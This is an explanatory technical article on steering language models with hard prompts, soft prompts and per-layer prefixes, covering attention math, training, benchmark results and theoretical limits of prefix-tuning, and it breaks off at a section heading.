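# Steering language models with prompt prefixes and prefix-tuning

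## What a prefix is and how a language model reads it

A large language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Material placed before the reply, called a prefix, can therefore change the reply without changing the model. A prefix can be ordinary text, such as an instruction, or numerical vectors that come from a training procedure and need not correspond to any words.

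Anthropic's *Give Claude a role*, an older page of documentation for the company's Claude models, compares two requests for a succinct explanation, for students, of why the sky is blue. The requests differ only in their opening sentence, which is "You are a kindergarten teacher" in one and "You are a graduate physics professor" in the other. The kindergarten answer describes sunlight hitting tiny gas molecules and bouncing around, and compares the sky to a big colorful painting. The professor's answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more efficiently than long ones, then discusses the red of sunrise and sunset. Nobody retrained the model between the two answers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's 2026 models, still recommends setting a role and adds that "Even a single sentence makes a difference".

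### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in that vocabulary. The embeddings of the input tokens and information about their order go into the first of a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small neural network.

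Attention is the part that matters most for prefixes. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ on its way into a layer. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for how much position $j$ should count at position $i$. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In notation close to that of Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, the weights $A_{ij}$ and the output $t_i$ are

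$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp\left((W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_r)/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls. Suppose three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the value at the top-scoring position, with some of the other two mixed in. A layer does this calculation in several parallel "heads", each with its own matrices, and combines the results.

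The sums run only over positions up to $i$. Because of this restriction, known as masking, the computation at each position can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows attention. In the original design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Attention is therefore the only step in which one position affects another, so a prefix can influence the reply only through attention. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they received, so the vector at each position is a running sum that passes up through the layers.

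After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives a one-word example of steering by context, in which adding "Barack" in front makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama".

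Because of masking, later tokens cannot change what the model computes at earlier positions, so the keys and values at those positions stay fixed. Programs that run language models store them in a key-value cache and, at each step, compute only what the newest token requires. A prefix therefore affects the reply only through its stored keys and values at each layer. If two prefixes of the same length leave identical entries in the cache, they have the same effect on all later computation, even if the prefixes themselves differ.

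In a chat product, text from several sources precedes the reply. A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message, though usage varies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI itself and uses "developer" for messages from whoever builds the application. Under its rules, a developer's instructions outrank a user's when the two conflict. The transformer architecture does not enforce this ranking. Petrov and colleagues point out that a transformer has no separation between system prompt, user input and response. They form a single sequence, and any priority given to the system prompt has to come from training.

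### Hard prompts, soft prompts and per-layer prefixes

Prefixes differ in where they enter the model. A hard prompt enters at the input, as tokens. The sentence about the kindergarten teacher is a hard prompt, and so is a system prompt of several pages. Whoever writes a hard prompt can choose any sequence of tokens, but only from the model's vocabulary.

A soft prompt enters one step later, where the embeddings go into the first layer. It is a short sequence of trained vectors, which need not equal the embedding of any token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, add a matrix of such vectors to the front of the embedded input and then run the model as usual. Training adjusts only these vectors. The model is called frozen because its weights stay fixed. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five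 vectors contains 20,480 numbers.

A per-layer prefix enters at every attention layer. Li and Liang, who gave prefix-tuning its name, define it through the activations $h_i$, meaning everything the layers compute at position $i$. Ordinarily the model works these out from the current token $z_i$ and the activations to its left. At the prefix positions, trained parameters $P_i$ take their place:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_i & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position,} \\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

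Each layer's share of $P_i$ is a key and a value, so prefix-tuning in effect writes entries into the key-value cache, and later tokens attend to them as if real tokens had produced them. Li and Liang describe the prefix as "virtual tokens". Petrov and colleagues use a slightly narrower formulation, in which training produces an input vector for each attention layer, and the frozen matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn that vector into a key and a value. Their version is easier to reason about, and the difference does not affect the ordering that follows.

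Each kind of prefix includes the previous kind as a special case. Using the embeddings of a hard prompt's tokens $S_1, \dots, S_n$ as a soft prompt gives the first layer exactly the same input, so the model behaves identically. But not every soft prompt corresponds to a hard prompt, because the vocabulary is finite. A one-token hard prompt for LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 possible values, whereas a single soft-prompt vector can be any point in a continuous space.

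A language model can respond to vectors between and beyond its word embeddings differently from how it responds to the nearest word. Petrov and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B. Prompting with each of the 32,000 tokens in turn gave 24,426 distinct completions. By varying one free vector in the same position, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token completions, even without an exhaustive search.

A soft prompt can be converted into a per-layer prefix by running the model on it, recording the activations at its positions in every layer, and using them as the prefix. The copy is exact because masking prevents anything the user types afterwards from changing those activations. The reverse is impossible in general, because a soft prompt sets only the input vectors and the frozen weights determine all the activations above them, while a per-layer prefix sets every layer independently. In a model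 with $L$ layers, a per-layer prefix has at least $L$ times as many adjustable numbers as a soft prompt of the same length, and most combinations of their values can't be produced by any input.

The ordering ranks prefixes by what they can express, not by how easily training finds a good one. Per-layer prefixes rank highest, but they are not equivalent to changing the weights, because the frozen matrices still determine how later tokens use the new keys and values.

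### Changing the weights or the activations instead

Prefixes are one of several ways to adapt a model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether they modify the weights, the input, or the activations during a run.

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task needs its own stored copy of the model. For GPT-3, each copy contains 175 billion weights.

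LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. It trains an addition to a weight matrix $W$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ with 8 columns and an $A$ with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them. The product $BA$ is as large as $W$ but has low rank, meaning that it can change the output in only a few independent directions (here at most eight). LoRA freezes the original weights, as prefix-tuning does, but it changes the matrices the model computes with, which a prefix never does.

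A steering vector represents a concept as a direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually add it at chosen layers while the model generates text. They often use prefixes to produce the activations from which they compute the vector. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had a language model write five system prompts for each of 275 characters, then asked three open models the same 240 questions under every prompt. They averaged the activations from replies that were fully in character and subtracted the result from the average for the model's default assistant persona. The resulting vector points from role-play towards the default assistant.

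Lu and colleagues then added multiples of this vector at a middle layer, at every token position. They told one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that it was a language model developed under Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The added vector is the same at every position, whereas a prefix acts through attention and so has more influence on tokens that attend to it strongly.

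In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Here we treat those examples as part of a hard prompt rather than as a separate method, because they are text and the model's weights don't change.

### Three ways to avoid a separate fine-tune

Prefixes are attractive because one model might serve many tasks or users without being fine-tuned for each. This description can refer to three different arrangements, and evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

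One option is to freeze the model's weights, train a soft prompt or per-layer prefix for each task, store these small files, and attach the right one to each request. Li and Liang suggest training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data, which would keep one person's data out of another's prefix. Each new task requires a training run and example data.

Alternatively, a developer can train the model to respond to prefixes. This changes the weights, but one round of training covers many settings, and a short piece of text then selects among them. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned during its initial training to condition on metadata such as keywords or web addresses. Lester and colleagues used a model of this kind as a baseline, tuning it on all their tasks jointly, with a text prefix naming the task. A new setting needs no further training if the model can extrapolate to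 it from those it was trained on. Otherwise, the developer has to train it again.

The most familiar arrangement is an ordinary model given written instructions, as in the example of the blue sky. "Ordinary" here includes fine-tuned models such as OpenAI's, which are trained on inputs formatted as conversations. Such training builds a general ability to follow instructions, but unlike the training of a model like CTRL, it does not teach the model a particular set of prefixes. A new task takes a sentence or two of writing, and success depends on whether the model already responds to such a sentence as intended.

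In preliminary experiments by Li and Liang, written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed on GPT-2 and BART and worked only on the much larger GPT-3. Yet with a trained prefix, a frozen GPT-2 turned tables into text about as well as a fully fine-tuned one, so the model was capable of the task even though written instructions had failed.

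## How a prefix is trained

Training a prefix works much like fine-tuning, except that it changes the prefix vectors instead of the model's weights. Both use examples of the desired output and gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts these numbers in small steps to reduce the model's error.

### The training loop

Suppose the task is to describe a small data table in a sentence. Each training example has an input $x$, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", and a target $y$, such as "Starbucks serves coffee." Training then goes as follows:

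1. Choose a prefix length and give the prefix vectors $P$ starting values, which can be random numbers or vectors copied from real text.
2. Take a small batch of examples, place the prefix in front of each, and run the frozen model on the prefix, $x$ and $y$ together.
3. At each position in $y$, find the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.
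4. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient, which tells how much the loss would change if each number in $P$ rose slightly.
5. Move $P$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leave the weights alone, and return to step 2 with new examples.
6. After a set number of steps, or when scores on held-out examples stop improving, save $P$.

In symbols, with $\phi$ for the frozen weights, $z_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $h_{<i}$ for all activations to its left, the objective is

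$$\min_{P} \; -\sum_{i \in y} \log p_{\phi}(z_i \mid h_{<i}).$$

Li and Liang use the same loss for fine-tuning, but minimize it over $\phi$. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026), a study of prefix-tuning for mathematical and scientific reasoning, sums the loss over every token of the training text rather than only the target.

The frozen weights still take part in step 4, because the gradient has to pass back through them to reach the prefix. Consider one attention head, with a trained key $k_p$ and value $v_p$ at prefix position $p$. Let $q_i$ be the query at a later position $i$, $A_{ip}$ the attention it pays to the prefix position, $t_i$ the head's output there, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Differentiating the attention formula gives

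$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_p} = \sum_i A_{ip}\, g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_p} = \sum_i A_{ip}\, \big(g_i^\top (v_p - t_i)\big)\, \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Both expressions contain $A_{ip}$, so if later tokens attend very little to a prefix position, its key and value get almost no gradient and barely change. This is one reason starting values matter so much in the experiments below.

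Hard prompts can't be trained this way because there are no small steps between tokens. Someone has to write them or run a search over combinations of tokens, and Li and Liang describe that search as computationally challenging.

Freezing the weights saves memory, because training no longer requires storing a gradient and other data for every weight. It saves less time, since each step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards. In Li and Liang's experiments, one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix-tuning and about 0.3 hours with fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues needed nearly four hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips to train a soft prompt of 100 vectors for an 11-billion-weight model on one set of yes-or-no questions.

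The method has changed little since. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how stable models' judgments about syllogisms are, applies it to recent open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. The study trains only the prefix, which consists of 8 or 16 embedding vectors that start as small random numbers.

### Counting the numbers in a prefix

GPT-2 Medium, the smaller of the two GPT-2 models that Li and Liang used, has 345 million weights and 24 layers. Each key and each value is 1,024 numbers long. A prefix with ten positions therefore contains

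$$2 \times 24 \times 10 \times 1{,}024 = 491{,}520$$

numbers, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. That is about 0.14% of the size of the model. Li and Liang round it to 500,000 for the dataset on which they used ten positions, and to 250,000 for the two on which they used five.

A soft prompt of ten vectors in the same model would have 10,240 numbers, 48 times fewer than the ten-position prefix. At two bytes per number, the prefix takes up just under a megabyte, while a fine-tuned copy of the model takes up about 690 megabytes.

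### Prefixes for tables and summaries

Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning in 2021 on two kinds of writing task. For table-to-text, they used GPT-2 and three datasets. E2E has about 50,000 restaurant descriptions, WebNLG has 22,000 examples from 14 subject areas, and DART has 82,000 on open-ended topics. They compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning and with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the model's frozen layers. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Medium in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches human-written references.

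| Method | Trained share of weights | E2E | WebNLG, seen topics | WebNLG, unseen topics | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Adapters | 3% | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.1% | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

Prefix-tuning roughly matched full fine-tuning on E2E and DART, and it beat adapters of the same size everywhere. Its largest lead over fine-tuning was almost 18 points, on WebNLG topics absent from the training data. With GPT-2 Large, that lead shrank to 4.6 points (47.7 against 43.1), mostly because fine-tuning improved. The larger adapters did better than prefix-tuning on unseen topics, so the advantage seems to come from leaving the original weights alone rather than from anything special about prefixes. Li and Liang suggest this too, though they call the reason an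 open question.

The two methods also made different errors on unfamiliar topics. Prefix-tuned models tended to leave facts out, whereas fine-tuned ones more often contradicted the table. Both could also invent details. Given a table about a cruise ship owned by the company Costa Crociere, both wrongly mentioned Costa Rica.

Summarisation was harder for prefix-tuning, which did worse than fine-tuning when trained and tested on the full dataset. Li and Liang used XSUM, a dataset of 225,000 BBC articles, and BART, a model with one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares with a reference summary. Fine-tuning scored 37.25, a prefix with 2% as many numbers as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that XSUM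 has about four times as many examples as the table datasets on average, that its inputs are 17 times longer, and that summarising requires picking out what matters in an article. When they trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, the prefix scored 31.51 and fine-tuning scored 30.26.

Prefix-tuning also did better than fine-tuning when training data were scarce. Li and Liang drew random training sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, five of each size, with two training runs per set. Prefix-tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the training sets grew. When a test table listed a café called The Eagle with an average customer rating, models fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples described the rating as low, while the prefix-tuned ones reported it correctly.

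GPT-2 and BART are small by current standards, and prefix-tuning has fallen behind LoRA on more recent models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes this to the prefix's signal being confined to the attention head.

### Length, depth and position

Li and Liang also tested prefixes of different lengths. Scores rose with length up to about 10 positions for table-to-text and 200 for summarisation, then fell slightly. Training loss kept falling beyond those lengths, so the longer prefixes were probably overfitting.

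Training vectors at every layer instead of only at the input mattered much more. On E2E, the full prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, while training only the input embeddings, which amounts to a soft prompt, scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty. A soft prompt can imitate any written prompt of the same length, so Li and Liang take its best possible score as an upper limit on what a search over written prompts could reach. The limit applies only to prompts of the same length, and the measured scores equal it only if training found the best soft prompt, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

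Infix-tuning places the trained vectors between the input table and the output instead. It scored between 66.7 and 67.9, slightly below prefix-tuning, probably because masking prevents vectors placed after the table from changing how the model processes the table.

### Soft prompts and model size

The poor result for input embeddings came from a model with 345 million weights. Lester and colleagues tested whether it would hold for larger models by training only soft prompts, without per-layer vectors, for five sizes of Google's T5 model, from about 77 million weights to 11 billion. For each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, they trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps.

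On the small models, soft prompts did clearly worse than fine-tuning. The gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights it was gone. At that size, a soft prompt matched even a T5 fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, with an average score of 90.5. Soft prompts also beat written ones by a wide margin. A frozen T5 with 783 million weights and a trained soft prompt outscored GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger but had only a written prompt with a few worked examples.

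Almost every other choice also mattered less in larger models. Most of the models needed more than one vector and gained little beyond 20, but the largest did well with one. The largest model reached the same score with 5 vectors as with 150, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters. Starting the vectors from the embeddings of the answer labels (such as "true" and "false") worked best for smaller models and made no difference for the largest.

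The model's training before freezing also mattered. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text marked with placeholder tokens, so every output it had learned to produce began with a placeholder. This tendency is easy to remove by fine-tuning but hard to remove with a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 for another 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text, then froze it and used the same model for every task. Without this extra training, some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer label. The largest model again worked well without it.

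Freezing the weights often helped on unfamiliar material, as in Li and Liang's work. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested on other sources. The soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions from school textbooks, while fine-tuning scored 54.3. The soft prompt's advantage was about one point or less on biomedical papers and exam questions, and fine-tuning was slightly ahead on film plots and another Wikipedia dataset.

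### Trained vectors in every layer for smaller models

Few people in 2021 could run a model with 10 billion weights, and soft prompts had succeeded only on fairly simple tasks. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) put trained vectors back into every layer and tested them on models with 335 million to 10 billion weights. Most were models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which label text rather than write it. The method is close to prefix-tuning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their main contribution was to show that it works on language-understanding tasks and on smaller models, while training only 0.1% to 3% as many numbers as the model has weights.

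Their one change to the output was to train a small classifier on top of the model instead of having it produce a word such as "true". The prefix is therefore not the only trained part, but the classifier has only a few thousand parameters and made no significant difference in a separate comparison.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa-large scored 86.9% with full fine-tuning, 62.3% with vectors at the input only and 84.8% with vectors in every layer. A model with 10 billion weights scored about the same with all three methods, which agrees with the results of Lester and colleagues. The gap was widest on SQuAD 1.1, where the model has to mark the exact words in a passage that answer a question. RoBERTa-large scored 94.6 out of 100 with fine-tuning and 94.4 with vectors in every layer, but only 12.0 with vectors at the input only.

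Liu and colleagues found that putting vectors in every layer closed most of the gap with fine-tuning in nearly every case. This supports the view that soft prompts fail on small models because they have too little influence on the model, not because the frozen model lacks the ability. However, the results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the method is comparable to fine-tuning "universally across various model scales". On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have no answer, BERT-large scored 73.5 with the method and 81.9 with fine-tuning.

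In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, putting prefix vectors in the later layers always worked better than putting the same number in the earlier ones. On one task, layers 17 to 24 did almost as well as all 24. The best prefix length depended on the task: fewer than 20 positions for simple classification and around 100 for labelling individual words.

### Starting values and the small network

Step 5 of the training loop is simplified. When Li and Liang updated the prefix directly, training was unstable, very sensitive to the starting values and the size of each step, and ended with slightly worse scores. So they trained a smaller matrix $P'$ and a network that turns each of its rows into a row of the prefix:

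$$P[i,:] = \mathrm{MLP}\big(P'[i,:]\big).$$

In reparameterisation, gradient descent updates a smaller matrix $P'$ and a network that computes the prefix $P$ from it. For table-to-text, each row of $P'$ has 512 numbers and each row of $P$ has 49,152 (a key and a value for each of 24 layers). A single matrix mapping one size to the other has about 25 million entries, some fifty times as many as a ten-position prefix. These extra parameters are needed only until training ends, when the network computes the prefix one last time and only the result is kept.

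Why should such a detour help? Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, point to a side effect. When the network produces the prefix, the key and the value at each position come from the same vector $p'$:

$$p^K = \sigma_1(p'), \qquad p^V = \sigma_2(p').$$

Without the network, training has to find the key and value for each prefix position separately, as two unrelated sets of numbers. The key determines which tokens attend to the position and the value determines what they receive, so learning about one could plausibly help with learning the other.

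Le and colleagues quantified this in a simplified setting. They considered a single attention head with a "true" prefix and studied how accurately least squares can recover that prefix from $n$ noisy examples of the head's output. If keys and values are unrelated, the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$. If they share a source, the error shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, or about $(\log n / n)^{1/4}$ when several prefix vectors are fitted where there is really one. They proved the faster rates both when the key and value are the same vector and when a one-layer network with a suitable nonlinearity produces them.

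Starting from 10,000 examples, halving the error takes a total of 100 million examples if the error is of order $1/\log n$, fewer than 50,000 at the faster rate, and a little over 200,000 at the square root of that rate.

The theorems assume, however, that the true prefix has the shared form, so they do not show that sharing helps when the best key and value are unrelated. They also concern how much data it takes to recover a prefix, whereas Li and Liang's problem was unstable training.

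Le and colleagues tested this more directly. With BART on XSUM, ROUGE-L was 34.36 with the network and 29.89 without it. The differences on table-to-text were smaller, such as 69.9 against 68.0 BLEU on E2E. They also tested an image-recognition transformer on five sets of fine-grained categories, such as bird species and car models, where average accuracy was 88.3% with the network and 82.3% without it. On the same images, using one vector for both key and value, with no network, also consistently beat using separate vectors. That is good evidence that sharing itself accounts for part of the improvement. A soft prompt shares in this way automatically, because the frozen model computes both key and value from the same vector. This may be part of why Lester and colleagues could train theirs directly.

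Other results are mixed. Liu and colleagues reported comparisons on four datasets, and the network improved results on two, made little difference on a third and worsened them on the fourth.

Better starting values can also steady training. Li and Liang had already found that, with little data, random starting values gave low and erratic scores. Starting from the activations of real words fixed much of this. Task-related words such as "summarization" worked slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant" or "divide", but even the irrelevant words beat random values.

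In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained short key-value caches to stand in for long documents, updating the caches directly, without a separate network. On questions about long medical records, a cache that started from random vectors reached 29.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.3% when the cache started from the keys and values of random tokens, and to 55.3% when it started from those of the document's opening tokens. Keeping the first position fixed also made training more stable.

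A follow-up, *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), offers a likely explanation: keys act as routers that direct attention to the right values. Keys copied from real text already fit the frozen model's queries. A random key may draw attention from the wrong tokens or from none, and a key that draws none receives almost no gradient.

The network may still help even when the prefix has good starting values. Gupta and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2, training prefixes of many sizes on about 400,000 maths problems. Generating the prefix with a network raised accuracy at every size, most of all for the smallest prefixes. Starting from the text of worked examples also raised accuracy at every size.

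## What a prefix can and cannot change inside attention

A prefix gives later tokens extra keys and values to attend to, and the frozen weights determine everything else. Petrov and colleagues used this to derive, with a little algebra, exactly what a prefix can do to the output of one attention layer. Researchers disagree about how much this result explains, because a real model has dozens of layers and a prefix can affect all of them.

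### The output of one attention layer

The exponentiated scores in one attention head are $e_{ij} = \exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$. Without a prefix, the head's attention weights are $A_{ij} = e_{ij}/\sum_r e_{ir}$ and its output is $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, as before.

Now add a prefix with a single position, whose key is $k_p$ and whose value is $v_p$. The scores between input tokens stay the same, but the denominator gains one term. The prefix takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, and the weight on every input position shrinks by the same factor:

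$$\alpha_i = \frac{e_{ip}}{e_{ip} + \sum_r e_{ir}}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{e_{ip} + \sum_r e_{ir}} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Adding up the weighted values gives the new output:

$$t'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\, v_p .$$

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two earlier positions, and the prefix takes a share $\alpha = 0.4$ of the attention. The weights become 0.42 and 0.18, which are still in the ratio 7 to 3, and the output is 60% the old output and 40% $v_p$. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other input token, no prefix can make it attend more to a different one.

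The share $\alpha_i$ can differ from token to token, because some queries match the prefix's key better than others, but the value $v_p$ is the same for every input. A one-position prefix can therefore only pull the layer's output towards one fixed vector, more strongly at some positions than at others. Fine-tuning does not have this restriction, because changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ changes the scores themselves, so a token can attend most to a position it previously ignored. Petrov and colleagues checked the algebra on LLaMA's first layer, where a prefix left the relative attention over the input unchanged and shifted the output in a constant direction.

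A prefix with $n$ positions takes a total share $\alpha_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}$, and the output becomes

$$t'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_{ik}\, v_k .$$

The ratios of attention within the input still don't change, but the added vector can now point in different directions for different queries, anywhere within the space that the $n$ values span. Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes this direction varied little, because the attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. They suggest that each prefix vector is subject to competing demands, since the same vector determines both how much attention it receives, through $W_K$, and the direction of the shift, through $W_V$. This explanation fits poorly with Le and colleagues' finding that deriving the key and the value from one vector improved accuracy.

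### Sorting in the other direction

To test how this restriction affects learning, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order. The training data were random sequences of ten digits between 0 and 7, each followed by its sorted version. Averaged over ten training runs, the model sorted 91% of sequences perfectly. They then tried to teach it to sort in descending order.

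Full fine-tuning reached 85% on the new task. A one-position prefix reached 0% and also stopped the model from sorting in ascending order. The attention weights show why the prefix failed. The original model attended first to the smallest digits and then to larger ones. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but with the prefix the model still attended to the zeros first.

This is roughly the smallest model that could show the effect. It has only one layer, so no later layer can compensate for a fixed attention pattern, and a single prefix position can only shift the output towards one vector. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often the same limitation would affect a large model.

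### Why a prefix can still select any output

In the same paper, Petrov and colleagues proved two theorems that seem to contradict the restriction. They constructed a transformer with one attention layer, two heads and a three-layer MLP, and showed that a single soft-prompt vector can make it produce any sequence of tokens up to its maximum length. In a second construction, one vector can specify any mapping from a one-token input to a one-token reply. A vocabulary of three tokens allows 27 such mappings. A one-token hard prompt can select at most three of them, while one soft-prompt vector can select any.

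The vector works as a lookup table. If $m(1), \dots, m(V)$ are the desired replies to the $V$ possible inputs, its entries are $m(1)/V, \dots, m(V)/V$. Attention retrieves the vector in the same way for every input, and the rest of the network selects the entry for that input, so no mapping requires a new attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues do not expect ordinary models to work like this, because such models learn from tokens rather than from tables packed into vectors. Building the vector also requires knowing every desired reply in advance, which would make training unnecessary.

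Other theorems extend the idea to continuous functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that map sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors and are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes at most $L$ times as much as the input, for some fixed $L$. For any such $L$ and any permitted average error, the paper constructs a single transformer that can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt for each.

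The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, numbers every possible function on that grid, and builds all of them into the weights. The prompt only selects which function to use. If the input and output are each one number between 0 and 1, rounded to steps of 0.1, there are $10^{10}$ functions. With two numbers each, there are $10^{200}$.

In the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov objects that this lets the model memorise every mapping in advance, and that a more precise approximation needs a larger model. Petrov instead required one fixed model to reach any precision, with only the prefix growing. A single attention head is enough for continuous functions on the surface of a sphere, a result first published in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024). The prefix keys act as control points scattered over the sphere,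 and the prefix values hold the desired outputs at those points. An input attends mostly to nearby control points, so the head outputs roughly the average of their values. For functions of whole sequences, Petrov used a transformer whose depth grows with sequence length but not with precision.

The prefix length that the proof shows to be sufficient grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $m$ is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8. At $m=8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by about $10^{114}$. This is only an upper bound on the length required, so shorter prefixes may well work.

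These theorems all rely on weights that someone designed for the purpose. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, dropped this requirement and used one attention layer with random, untrained weights. Suppose the target function is known at $n$ sample points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with values $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Their soft prompt has one vector per sample. Each vector has to produce a particular attention score with any query, and a particular number when the layer reads out its value. Both requirements are linear equations in the vector's entries, and with random Gaussian weights they have a solution with probability one, provided the model's vectors are at least two entries longer than the input. For a query $x$, the layer then outputs approximately

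$$\frac{\sum_{i} \exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\right) y_i}{\sum_{i} \exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\right)} ,$$

an average of the known values in which nearby samples count most. The constant $h$ sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. Statisticians have used this formula, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, since 1964.

One unwanted term remains, because the query also attends to itself. Hsu and Lai suppress it by adding a constant to every score that involves the prompt. This pushes $\alpha_i$ towards 1, so the output comes almost entirely from the prompt rather than from the old output $t_i$. It also resolves the apparent contradiction with the fixed attention pattern, because the ratios within the input never change but no longer matter, and the query's attention to the prompt can vary. Petrov gives the same explanation for the result on the sphere.

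In Hsu and Lai's result, the input is a single token, so there is no attention pattern over the input for a prompt to change. Reducing the approximation error takes more prompt vectors, especially in higher dimensions. For Lipschitz functions on a two-dimensional surface, halving the squared error takes about four times as many prompt vectors, and their lengths may have to double. On a ten-dimensional surface, it takes about 64 times as many vectors.

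*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves a similar result for prompts that encode smooth functions, and *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. All of these proofs show that a suitable prompt exists. They do not imply that training will find it, as the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes about the prefix result. Petrov adds that the proofs ignore the limited numerical precision and normalisation layers of real models, and leaves open whether pretraining produces a model for which such prompts exist. What a pretrained model can do in response to a prompt also depends on the tasks in its training data, which *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) analyses in Bayesian terms.

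### Pairs of examples that no prompt can fit

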